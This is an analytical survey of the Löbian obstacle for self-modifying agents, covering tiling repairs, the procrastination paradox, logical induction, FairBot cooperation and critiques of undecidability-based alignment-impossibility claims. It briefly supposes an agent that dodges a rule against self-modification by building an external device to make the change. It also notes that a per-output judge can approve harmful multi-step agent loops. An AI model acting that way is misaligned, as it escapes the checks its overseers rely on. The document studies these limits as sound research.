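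The theorems of Tκ are true for every value of κ, so we can conclude from outside the system that an action the agents prove safe for κ steps is safe for any finite number of steps. The agents cannot draw this conclusion, because they only prove safety for κ steps and cannot prove that κ isn't 0.

### Scoring the repairs

The 2013 paper sets out four desiderata for a solution.

Indefinitely tiling trust means that agents can go on approving successors for ever, without the mathematics they trust dropping below some fixed level.

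An agent has reflectively coherent quantified belief if, whenever it believes that it can prove φ(n) for every number n, it also believes that φ(n) holds for every n. PA lacks this property. In the hydra game, PA proves that it can prove φ(n) for every height n, but it does not prove that φ(n) holds for every n.

Reflective trust is an agent's trust in its own current theory. This trust would let the agent infer φ from knowing that it can prove φ.

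Naturalistic trust requires an agent to treat itself and its successors as parts of the world, and to trust a reasoner because of what it can verify about how that reasoner works. Without this requirement, a designer could easily avoid the obstacle by dividing actions into external ones, which must provably achieve the goal, and internal ones, which must provably leave the agent following the same rule. The agent would then never need to conclude that its successor's proofs are true. But this division is hard to maintain when the agent is a physical object. If the rule forbids some change to the agent's program, the agent might build an external device that makes the change.

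| Repair | Indefinitely tiling trust | Reflectively coherent quantified belief | Reflective trust | Naturalistic trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of theories | No, the levels run out | No | No | Yes, for successors in weaker theories |
| Herreshoff's guarded descent | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fallenstein's sound descent | Yes, for goals that one counterexample would refute | No | No | Yes, for the same goals |
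| Fallenstein's parameter | Yes, for κ steps | Only if κ > 0 | Only if κ > 0, and with κ lowered by 1 | Yes, if κ > 0 |

The guarded descent does especially badly on quantified belief. Its agents can prove ψ(n) for each number n, but they also prove that ψ(n) fails for some n.

No consistent theory of this kind can fully meet either of the middle two desiderata. Löb's theorem rules out reflective trust directly. For quantified belief, let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that it has a proof of φ(n) for every n. If n does not code such a proof, T can check that. If n does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). A coherent T would then conclude that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, thereby proving its own consistency.

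Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claim in their abstract to avoid the obstacle by technical methods, but concede that this only partly addresses the underlying puzzles of rational coherence. The claim is best read as covering indefinitely tiling trust and naturalistic trust. The puzzles remain for the middle two desiderata, which concern an agent's attitude to its own reasoning.

### Technical solutions

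Footnote 23 of the paper describes the repairs as technical rather than fundamental solutions and disclaims practical relevance for them. These qualifications make sense, since the guarded descent meets the formal demand by giving its agents a false belief about set theory, which nobody would want them to have for any other reason. The parameter κ avoids false beliefs, but it's hard to say what an agent would believe about κ, because the agent could not determine its value by any experiment or calculation.

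Both repairs also depend on knowledge that the agents lack. We can see that Herreshoff's guards will never fail because we accept that ZF is consistent, but his agents are sure that one will. Fallenstein's agents can't rule out that κ is 0, though we can see that it could be any number. A fundamental solution would explain how an agent could have good grounds, from its own point of view, for trusting reasoning like its own, whereas these repairs show that a line of agents can behave as if it had them.

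These constructions are still useful because they show that a line of proof-using agents need not stop or lose strength with every generation, as Löb's theorem might seem to imply. One consistent counterexample is enough to show this, however odd its beliefs are. Comparing the plain descent with the guarded one also shows that the contradiction depends on PA being able to prove that every theory in the sequence vouches for the next. It disappears when PA can prove this only for one theory at a time.

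A technical solution can also be used in later work, even if nobody understands why an agent should reason that way. Later in the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give the successor sensors whose readings the parent can't foresee. The parent could prove the successor safe for each combination of readings separately, but thirty on-off sensors have more than a billion combinations. To avoid proving each case, the parent reasons in set theory about whether the successor's beliefs are true of the world. Each parent then needs a slightly stronger set theory than its successor, so the tower returns. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff expected a parameter like κ to remove it again but did not write out a proof.

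Tiling proofs can also move from one formal setting to another. Fallenstein and Soares had given a tiling proof for proof-based agents in environments with certain convenient properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) translates that proof into causal graphs, which are diagrams showing which variables influence others, and shows that graphs with a particular structure have the properties the proof requires. The translation also simplifies the conditions for building a tiling "meliorizer", an agent that keeps a current plan and considers replacing it whenever it finds another.

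## Testing whether the difficulty belongs to the problem or to the formalism

Löb's theorem is about formal theories, and nobody expects a real AI to act only on what it can prove. The Löbian obstacle might therefore be an artefact of the formalism, meaning that it would disappear if researchers modelled the problem another way. They can test this by changing the model's assumptions one at a time and checking whether the obstacle remains.

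A difficulty can disappear because a new formalism leaves out part of the problem. A parent that simulates its successor never runs into Löb's theorem, but only because it already knows what the successor will do. A fair test must still require the parent to approve a successor whose actions it cannot predict. The difficulty can also return in another form, so checking whether Löb's theorem still applies isn't enough.

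### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares start by dropping the logic. Suppose an agent's only goal is for itself or some later version of itself to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code.

The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found a good argument that a later version will. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so waiting is acceptable, and it waits. Every later version reasons in the same way, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

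The argument needs only an agent that trusts the reasoning of its next version, not code numbers or self-referential sentences. In the formal version, pressing is worth 1, waiting is worth whatever the next version's choice is worth, and the fallback action is to press. If the agent's theory contains its own soundness schema, the agent can reason that its next version will either press, which is worth 1, or have a proof that waiting is worth at least 1. The schema implies that whatever the next version has proved is true, so the agent can prove that waiting is worth at least 1, and it waits.

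A theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent and proves everything, but this doesn't fully explain the paradox, which also arises in a repair whose theories are consistent. Demski (2015), in *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, reports that agents using Herreshoff's guarded descent put off the goal forever, while Fallenstein's parameter and the descent that passes on only consistency both avoid this.

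In the guarded descent, each agent fully trusts the next one's theory, so it can accept a proof that a later agent will press the button. In the other descent, an agent trusts its successor only about claims that a single counterexample would refute. "Somebody will press the button eventually" is not such a claim, because no finite amount of waiting refutes it. With the parameter, the goal becomes that somebody presses within κ steps. Since κ might be 0, waiting might already miss the deadline, so the first agent can't prove that waiting is acceptable and presses the button.

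An agent that reasons in ZFC also presses the button, because it cannot complete the argument for waiting. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A good repair has to let an agent trust its successors enough to approve harmless rewrites, but not so much that it leaves its work to them forever.

### The same paradox without proofs

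Fallenstein and Soares argued in 2014 that the difficulty was not specific to proofs. They cited a system by Paul Christiano and others that assigns probabilities to logical sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities. The system was an attempt to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

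*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a simpler version. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even when the program consults the same oracle. Let Bᵢ be the oracle's probability that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Agent i must press if Bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and may press or not if Bᵢ₊₁ is 1.

Suppose Bᵢ were below 1. Then Bᵢ₊₁ would also be below 1, because Bᵢ covers the agents after i. But agent i would then have to press, which would make Bᵢ equal to 1. So every Bᵢ must be 1, and in that case no agent has to press. The oracle can therefore assign probability 1 to somebody pressing the button while every agent waits, without breaking any of the rules.

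Commenters on the post doubted that this was a real problem. One pointed out that the agents' argument is a recursion without a base case, because each agent relies on the next to act and none ever does. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a countdown, some agent presses the button. Another commenter found the paradox hard to take seriously because endless deferral seems impossible in real life.

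Reducing the value of later presses would probably help too. If a press after t steps is worth 0.9ᵗ, waiting is worth at most 0.9 and pressing now is worth 1, so the agent presses now however much it trusts its successors. A defender of the problem agreed that one could probably prove such a result whenever sufficiently late actions make little difference, but asked whether there is any t for which a wonderful civilisation that lasts t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Someone who thinks there is no such t would reject the assumption that sufficiently late actions make little difference.

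The objections narrow the paradox to cases where the future has no last moment and achieving the goal later is just as good as achieving it sooner. Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the paradox in these cases, so it can't be a by-product of Gödel's or Löb's theorem.

### A finite universe

One can also change the assumptions about the world instead of the logic. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), starts from a physics estimate that our universe can hold at most 10^120 bits, or 10^90 if gravity is left out. He argues that Peano arithmetic, which has infinitely many numbers, introduces unnecessary theoretical problems for an agent in such a universe.

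A world with a fixed number of bits has only finitely many possible states, histories, policies and programs, so "for every" is shorthand for a long "and". If each register in the two-register example can hold only a digit from 0 to 9, the parent's conclusion about every a and b that S might write is 100 statements joined by "and", one for each pair. Without true quantifiers, the theory reduces to the logic of "and", "or" and "not", in which a mechanical procedure can settle every question. Hibbard's theory is therefore consistent, complete and decidable, and Löb's theorem does not apply to it.

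The drawback is the length of the lists. Two registers of 64 bits each have 2^128 possible contents, about 3 × 10^38, and a parent that checked a billion of them per second would need about 10^22 years to check them all. A world of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than Hibbard's lower estimate of the number of bits in the universe. So an agent inside the universe could never write out the lists its theory requires.

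A parent agent that cannot check every case has to use short general arguments, and if it relies on its successor's arguments, it needs a reason to trust them. Hibbard's theory avoids the theorem, but it answers the question of trust only for an agent that can examine every possibility, which amounts to simulating the successor. Hibbard suggests that limited memory and speed, along with inaccurate models of the environment, are more serious for real agents than the logical problems.

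His other proposal, a self-modelling agent, accounts more fully for those limits. The agent records how much utility followed each of its past actions, and learns a model that predicts the utility following an action from the agent's situation, including its computing resources. It then takes the action with the highest predicted value. Because it does not work through its future decisions, it does not need to assume what form it will have when it makes them.

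Hibbard compares this to a study by Diogo Ferreira, who found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and how well it plays. Such a relation can be used to estimate an improved program's strength before anyone has built it, and without knowing any of its moves. This meets the demand for trust without prediction, on statistical grounds. But the estimate is only as reliable as the past data behind it, and those data may not reveal the danger of a change that is fatal about once in a thousand times.

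### Asking for the proof later

Another change keeps the logic and the infinite numbers but requires less of the parent. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, considers a program that may be offered chocolate, or may be shown the source code of another program Y and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. It should take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but every chain of successors must keep taking the chocolate.

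The natural design is a program that accepts Y if it can prove good(Y), where good(Y) means that every finite chain of accepted successors starting from Y takes the chocolate. This program cannot accept a copy of itself. To prove that the copy is good, it would have to prove

□good(Y) → good(Y)

for every Y. If Y is a program that refuses chocolate, good(Y) is false, and the theory would be proving its own consistency.

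Payor replaces "good" with a weaker property, which we can call "safe":

safe(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □safe(Y)

The definition refers to itself only inside the box, so the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a property exists. Now let the program accept Y if it can prove safe(Y). To prove that a copy of itself is safe, it has to prove that the copy takes the chocolate and that □safe(Y) implies □safe(Y), which is trivial. The program therefore accepts a copy that uses exactly the same theory.

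This is neat, but it moves the difficulty to a step the program can't prove. To conclude from safe(X) that a whole chain takes the chocolate, one has to infer safe(Y) from □safe(Y) at every link, and that requires trust in the theory. We can supply this trust from outside, but the program can't, so it accepts successors without being able to conclude that they will go on taking the chocolate.

The example also separates questions about chocolate from questions about successors, much like the division between external and internal actions that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought a physical machine could not maintain. Payor calls the trick brittle and specific to its problem, and points out that the program does not accept a successor that merely looks for a proof that a proof of safety exists. The result appears in an unreviewed forum post, and Payor notes that somebody else had proposed the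 idea 13 years earlier.

A similar idea appears in programming language research. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin discusses systems that can inspect and modify themselves while running. Amin argues that requiring a proof for every modification makes it possible to prove properties of such a system even though it keeps changing, and that progress in verification and large language models makes this worth revisiting. Checking each proof when the change is made is good engineering practice, and it avoids the Löbian obstacle as long as nobody wants to replace the proof checker with a new one that the old one has to trust.

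### Probability in place of proof

The most thoroughly studied change is to let agents act on probabilities, which avoids the Löbian obstacle, as Armstrong noticed in 2013. The sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 30%" shows why. It is false if the system gives it 30% and true if the system gives it 29%, so a system with exact access to its own probabilities would contradict itself. Christiano's system avoids this because it has access to them as precisely as you like, but never exactly.

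That small uncertainty stops Löb's proof, which needs the third derivability condition, □φ → □□φ. In the probabilistic version, a system that gives φ a probability of at least 91% can be sure that it gives φ more than 90.9%, or 90.99%, but not that it gives φ at least 91%. Let L be the sentence "if the system gives L at least 90%, then φ". Löb's steps lead to "if the system gives L at least 91%, then φ", which is weaker than L because it leaves out probabilities from 90% up to but not including 91%. In the original proof, the corresponding line is exactly L, and the rest of the proof depends on that.

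The sentence 0 = 1 is also a direct counterexample to a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. The system can disprove 0 = 1, so it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 1%. It can therefore prove "if the system gives 0 = 1 a probability of at least 99%, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the condition is false. If the theorem held, the system would then have to prove 0 = 1, and it does not. PA, by contrast, can't rule out that it proves 0 = 1.

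So the impossibility is specific to proof and doesn't apply to trust in general. But removing this obstacle doesn't produce an agent. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced Christiano's system, warned that one would still need a computable version of the system and a demonstration of a self-modifying agent using it.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, met the first of these needs. The traditional argument for the laws of probability is that if your beliefs break them, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets on which you are certain to lose. This assumes that the bookmaker knows no more than you do. That assumption is unclear when the bets are about mathematics, because a bookmaker with a faster computer can work out digits of π that you could also have worked out, given time. Logical induction therefore requires only that no betting strategy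 that is simple and takes little computing time can exploit your beliefs.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its future beliefs. As Payor summarises the result, the inductor's probability for X, conditional on its future self giving X a probability p, tends towards p. For example, today it may give "the trillionth digit of π is 7" a probability of 10%. Conditional on next year's version giving that sentence 95%, its probability is about 95%, even though it can't predict what next year's version will calculate. By contrast, an agent that reasons in PA cannot in general infer φ from "PA proves φ".

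However, the guarantee holds only in the long run. Payor points out that it allows any finite amount of misguided or adversarial belief, so a designer can't use it to predict what a particular inductor will believe after a week. He also asks why anyone should expect such a distribution to behave sensibly on the safety questions that matter.

Trusting a later belief is also different from trusting a later action. Demski and colleagues want to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory, which relies on commitments the agent would have made at the outset. But a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so commitments based on them would be nearly arbitrary. A second problem is that updateless decision theory averages over everything the agent might observe. For an agent that learns by thinking, an observation has to include its entire state of belief, and the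 sentence describing that state is much longer than any sentence the agent has assigned a probability so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification to deal with this second problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that it would yield a tiling theorem with further conditions on the agent's beliefs, but they have not proved one.

### Tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility

The results they do prove need stronger assumptions, and their best theorem is an example. Suppose a robot could rewire itself today so that it will take the left-hand road tomorrow. The proof compares this with doing something ordinary today and choosing the road tomorrow.

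1. Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire today and taking the left-hand road tomorrow anyway. This is an assumption of fairness, which excludes a world that rewards or punishes the rewiring itself.
2. Pretending and then going left is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action today and a road tomorrow.
3. The best combination is worth no more than taking the best ordinary action today and leaving tomorrow's road to the robot's own decision rule. This is another assumption.
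4. The robot already knows that its decision rule will choose tomorrow's road. It also assumes that considering tomorrow by itself leads to the same road as planning both days together. So leaving the road to the rule is worth the same as simply taking the best ordinary action today.

Rewiring is therefore worth no more than some ordinary action, so the robot never strictly prefers it, though it might still rewire itself if the two were tied. The robot never needs to know which road it will choose, so the result meets the demand for trust without prediction, at least in form.

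The argument depends mostly on the assumption in step 3. Suppose the best combination is worth 8, but the robot knows that it sometimes chooses badly and expects only 7.9 if it leaves the choice of road to its future self. Then fixing the road in advance could look better by 0.1. An agent that has not finished its calculations will usually be in this position, which is why Demski and colleagues regard the assumption as too strong. Another weakness is that the agent must form expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's system could do this without contradiction, but no computer could run it.

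They present the theorems as "mathematical sketches" and expect some limits to remain in any realistic version. For instance, an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken step 3 by allowing a gap such as the 0.1 above. It shows that the gap passes through the rest of the proof without growing, so if the agent expects to lose at most 0.1 by leaving the choice to its future self, it prefers rewiring by at most 0.1. The manuscript then places the agent in a repeated setting where the agent learns from results, and argues that the average gap shrinks to zero. The manuscript names no author and shows no sign of peer review, so its theorems are best treated as claims for now.

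The reliance on averages is a serious limitation for safety. Suppose an agent makes a bad choice at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After a million steps it has made seven bad choices, an average of 0.000007 per step, and the average keeps falling even though the bad choices never stop. This is good performance for an agent that can recover from its mistakes. But an average gives no protection if a single mistake can be fatal, and concern about such mistakes was a large part of why people wanted proofs in the first place.

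The manuscript also needs something to replace the agent's omniscience. One option is to assume that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. Without that assumption, the agent can settle for the best policy in a restricted class, or it can commit to exploring by trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. Exploration doesn't require the agent to carry out any irreversible self-modification, but it assumes that the agent survives every ordinary action it tries.

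### Programs that read each other's code

A second example shows how limited computing power affects a result of this kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) point out that applications of game theory often neglect the information that real players have from outside the game. The extreme case is a pair of programs that can read each other's source code.

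FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Provability logic offers a quick way to work out what it does. The method uses a row of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □φ is true in a world if φ is true in every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so □φ is true there for every φ, even 0 = 1. World 0 resembles the theory PA*, which contains the false statement that PA is inconsistent. If a statement about FairBot is true in every world, PA proves it. Otherwise, its actual truth value is the one it has in all sufficiently high-numbered worlds.

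Let C be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, so that C ↔ □C. If the opponent is instead a program that always defects, the statement that it cooperates is false in every world, so FairBot cooperates only in worlds where a falsehood is provable.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy cooperates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FairBot cooperates with its copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
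| The defector cooperates | No | No | No | No |
| FairBot cooperates with the defector | Yes | No | No | No |

In the top half, C is true in world 0 because every boxed statement is true there, then in world 1 because it is true in world 0, and so on. FairBot therefore cooperates with its copy. Against the defector it cooperates only in world 0, so in reality it defects, and the defector cannot exploit it. The definition of FairBot gives □C → C, so mutual cooperation also follows directly from Löb's theorem, the same theorem that prevents a parent from trusting its successor's proofs.

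Cooperation doesn't depend on Löb's theorem, since one can get the same outcome without it. Payor proposes two programs, each of which cooperates when it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. Let A mean that the first program cooperates and B that the second does, so that A ↔ □(A → B) and B ↔ □(B → A). The proof that both cooperate takes four steps.

1. A → □A. A is equivalent to a claim that something has a proof, and whenever there is a proof, PA can prove that there is one.
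2. □A → B. A proof of A is easily turned into a proof of "if B then A", and that is all the second program requires.
3. A → B. This follows from the two lines above.
4. A. PA has now proved A → B, which is the first program's condition for cooperating. The same argument with the letters exchanged gives B.

All of this assumes that the programs can search for proofs without limit. Critch showed in 2016 that FairBots can also succeed when each stops after checking every proof of up to k characters, even though each must prove something about a search as long as its own. The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem for limited resources. In outline, suppose a theory can prove, by a single argument that covers every k, that if φ(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then φ(k) is true. Then the theory proves φ(k) for every k above some threshold.

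The limited FairBots satisfy this condition when φ(k) is the statement that they cooperate. The proof must also be short enough for them to find. One general proof covers every k above the threshold, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. Even a million has only seven digits. If the general proof takes 100,000 characters, programs that search up to a million characters will find the proof they need and cooperate, while programs that stop at 100 will probably find nothing and defect.

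Critch's theorem shows that cooperation does not depend on infinite resources, but a limited search can still be too slow to be practical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10^170 strings of 100 characters, and the FairBots need proofs much longer than that. Practical programs would need a better way to find the proof than checking every string.

Limiting proof length also eases the original problem of trust, but only partly. For any particular k, PA can prove "if φ has a proof of at most k characters, then φ" by checking the finite list of candidate proofs. A parent could therefore trust a successor that never uses longer proofs. But if the parent checks every candidate to establish this, it has already done the successor's search. And for some φ, PA can't prove the statement for all k at once, because otherwise it would prove every instance of its own soundness schema. The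 obstacle therefore returns when the parent wants to approve successors whose searches may keep getting longer.

### Which parts survived

The strict impossibility and the loss of mathematical strength from one generation to the next are both artefacts of the formalism. An agent that reasons in a consistent theory can't prove that theory sound, but an agent that works with probabilities can come to trust its own later beliefs, and Armstrong's argument shows exactly which step of Löb's proof fails for such an agent. The loss of strength is likewise a feature of agents that insist on proof.

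The procrastination paradox still arises when proof is replaced with probability, which is good evidence that too much trust in one's successors is a danger in its own right. The paradox disappears if the goal includes a deadline or a penalty for delay, so whether it matters for a real machine depends mostly on what goals people give the machine.

The demand for trust without prediction survives only as a problem that nobody has fully solved. Demski and colleagues meet the demand by assuming that an agent already values its unknown future choice correctly, and the follow-up needs either long-run averages or further assumptions. Payor's program meets it but cannot conclude that its successors will behave. Nobody has proved that a better answer is impossible, and few people have looked for one, so the lack of a solution is much weaker evidence of a deep difficulty than Löb's theorem seemed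 to be.

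## Stating what the result shows, and how such results are misread

A correct derivation does not settle what the result implies for machines that nobody has built. Readers often conclude more from a theorem than its premises support, and sometimes the people who proved it do too.

### What constructions and obstacles support

Most results about toy formalisms are either constructions or obstacles. A construction shows that at least one design has a certain property. For example, Critch's length-limited FairBots cooperate despite their finite resources. An obstacle shows that no design that meets certain premises has a certain property. The Löbian obstacle, for instance, applies to a parent that acts only on proofs in a consistent theory and wants to approve successors that use the same theory and whose actions it cannot predict.

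An obstacle result is often more useful when read in reverse. If a machine does have good grounds for trusting its successors, at least one of the result's premises must not hold for it. It may work with probabilities, for example, or give its successors a weaker theory. Designers can therefore treat the premises as a list of assumptions to try dropping.

Neither kind of result tells you how likely anything is. Let Q be the statement that a future machine meets an obstacle's premises, and F the statement that it fails in the way the obstacle describes. If Q implies F, then

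P(F) ≥ P(Q)

Someone who gives Q a probability of 5% must give F at least 5%. But the 5% has to come from knowledge of how people build machines, and the theorem doesn't settle whether F holds in the other 95% of cases. A construction is even less help with probabilities, because it shows only that a design exists. Engineers might never find that design, or might prefer a cheaper one.

### How a false model can teach

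Other sciences also use models that nobody takes for accurate descriptions. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, lists several standard examples, including Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent two groups of households. A household moves if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours belong to its own group. Every household would be content in a local minority, yet the board usually ends up divided into large blocks of one kind. People who have seen the model tend to think differently about cities, even though it doesn't depict a real one.

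Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, argue that toy models give scientists understanding, and that the kind of understanding depends on whether the model is embedded in a well-confirmed theory. A Newtonian model of the sun and a single planet is embedded in this way. It leaves out the other planets, but we can use Newton's theory to calculate how little their pull would change the orbit, so the model can help explain how the planet actually moves. Schelling's model is autonomous, meaning that it isn't embedded in such a theory. Reutlinger and colleagues think that important autonomous models are sometimes best read as showing how something could happen. Schelling's checkerboard shows that segregation could arise without anyone wanting it, but not that it arose this way in Chicago.

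The tiling agents of 2013 are formulated in mathematical logic, which is very well understood but is not a theory of how machines behave. Nobody can use it to calculate how much the difficulty would shrink if the agents accepted strong evidence instead of proof. The formalism is therefore an autonomous model of AI, meaning that it is not derived from an established theory of machine behavior. It shows one way in which an agent with a fixed goal and flawless reasoning could be unable to approve a good successor.

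The philosopher Uskali Mäki compares modelling to experiment. An experimenter who wants to see how gravity acts on a feather pumps the air out of a tube, while a theorist assumes there is no air. Both isolate one factor by removing others. The result applies to feathers outdoors only because gravity pulls the same way when the air returns. Some of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplifications fit this account well, such as the removal of sensors and chance, but the requirement of proof does not, because it adds a constraint. The procrastination paradox is a better candidate for a successfully isolated factor, since it persists when probabilities replace proofs.

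The economist Robert Sugden argued in 2000 that Schelling's checkerboard model is better understood as an imaginary world than as a real city with parts removed. We infer things about the real world from the imaginary one by induction, much as we might expect a pattern found in several cities to appear in another. How far we should trust the inference depends on how credible the imaginary world is, given what we know about the real one. Toy formalisms in AI safety do rather badly by this standard, because we have no experience of agents that act only on theorems, whereas we all know people who would rather not be the only one of their kind in a street, as Schelling's model assumes.

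Nguyen (2019), in *It's not a game*, argues that a highly idealised model can represent its target accurately if people interpret it properly, and that it gives up precision in exchange for generality. On a map of an underground railway, for example, the lines are straight and the distances are wrong, but passengers know to read it only for the order of the stations and the places to change. A passenger who used it to estimate walking distances would be misreading it. By this account, a toy formalism needs something like a map key to show which of its features represent the target, and the misreadings below come from relying on features that the key would exclude.

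### Undecidability read as a barrier to safe AI

The strongest claims of impossibility usually start from a theorem about computation. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no system can be both truly general and certifiably safe over time. His main tool is Rice's theorem, which applies to any property that concerns what programs do, not how their code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property.

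No algorithm can always tell whether a program ever prints the word "attack". Suppose one could. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M silently and prints "attack" if M finishes. The algorithm's answer for the new program would show whether M ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every M.

Rice's theorem only rules out a single algorithm that is right about all programs. Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no verifier can certify the safe behaviour of a sufficiently powerful AI over all its possible inputs doesn't follow, because it is a claim about particular systems. For example, anyone can prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never print "attack". The theorem also applies to ordinary software, yet in 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the code of an operating-system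 kernel, seL4, meets its specification, without needing a method that would work for every kernel.

His argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem has the same gap. Any consistent theory that contains PA leaves some statements unsettled, and some of these may be true statements about the safety of programs. A designer can avoid those programs and build one whose safety the theory does prove. (Gumbau Mezquita also writes that first-order logic does not contain PA, although PA is itself a first-order theory.)

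He accepts that one can check a fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, even if the search would take impossibly long, but replies that a self-modifying AI does not stay fixed. His case therefore depends on his argument about change, which uses an update rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that for certain update rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its successor has the same safety status. He concludes that even if we know the present program is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be, and that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety.

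His own example refutes the claim about the next program. A program in the example counts as safe if it answers every input. The update rule keeps the program's answer to input 0 and deletes all the others, so the successor never answers every input and is always unsafe. An algorithm that always replies "the successor will be unsafe" is therefore always right. In this example, no algorithm can determine whether the present program is safe, but the conclusion assumes that we already know this.

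Whether the conclusion holds depends on how the program changes, and for some update rules it does hold. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input with a number no greater than 10. Suppose also that the successor answers 11 to input n if its parent answered 7 to any input up to n, and 0 otherwise. A safe parent then has a safe successor only if the parent never answers 7, and no algorithm can determine this for every safe parent.

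An invented calculator is a counterexample to the claim about lasting certificates. Multiplication problems are numbered from 1. On input 0 the calculator reports its version number, and on any other input it gives either the right answer or "don't know", both of which count as safe. If the version number is even, the update rule raises it by two and adds the answer to one more problem. If it is odd, the rule inserts a wrong answer. This rule meets the conditions of Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, because it makes some safe programs unsafe and turns a program that never responds into another that never responds. Starting from version 0, which stores no answers, the rule produces version 2 with one answer, version 4 with two, and so on for ever. By induction, every version in this line is safe, although no two behave alike.

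The calculator example is enough to show that the step fails, even though a calculator is not a general intelligence, because Gumbau Mezquita's proof uses no fact about intelligence beyond the conditions on the update rule. He concedes later in the paper that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict the changes a system may make, though this would reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement. It would be useful to know by how much, but undecidability provides no way to measure that.

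Other parts of his paper hold up better. For any finite set of test inputs, some possible program behaves well on all of them and badly elsewhere. This is a good reason not to treat test results as guarantees, although it doesn't affect a verifier that reads the code and checks a proof about it. He is also right that if a machine starts running its new version before the check has finished, it acts unchecked until then.

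### The same theorem read correctly

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, start from Rice's theorem too. They illustrate it with a program that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. But they emphasise that the theorem is about arbitrary AI systems. They conclude that designers should build systems from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, instead of trying to verify whatever training produces.

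They also describe a simple wrapper for any model that always finishes its computation, as a standard neural network does. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a default that it accepts. Every output of the combined system then satisfies the judge, however obscure the model is. Nobody has to verify the model itself, so Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle.

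The guarantee depends on the quality of the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing one is the main practical difficulty. They also warn that the guarantee can disappear when a model runs in a loop, as language models do when used as agents. The loop may never end, and a judge that approves outputs one at a time may approve a hundred steps that together do something harmful. They propose limiting the number of steps. In their earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they say that many AIs can't be proved aligned or misaligned, but that some can be proved aligned, and the aim should be to build from that set.

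Similar reasoning about a "barrier" has also appeared in a journal. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) calls perfect alignment "mathematically unattainable". Their preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), argues from Gödel that a general intelligence must be able to carry out any computation, so it will meet true statements that its formal framework cannot prove. It must then decide by heuristics or outside data, which may lead to unpredictable results. The preprint concludes that nobody can fully control such a system.

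The argument goes wrong when it moves from unprovable statements to uncontrolled behaviour. A machine that cannot prove whether an action is safe can decline to take it, and its designers can predict that it will decline. This might make the machine less useful, but it does not make it uncontrolled. It is also unclear how Gödel's theorem would apply to today's models. The online research note *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* points out that a large language model is not a first-order theory, so there is no formal definition of what it means for one to be consistent.

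The same caution applies to limits on filters. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends Gödel's theorem to systems that should process acceptable prompts and block undesirable ones. A system that blocks everything lets no undesirable prompt through, so such a limit can only apply to systems that must also let the acceptable prompts through. Many people would accept a filter that sometimes blocks a harmless request.

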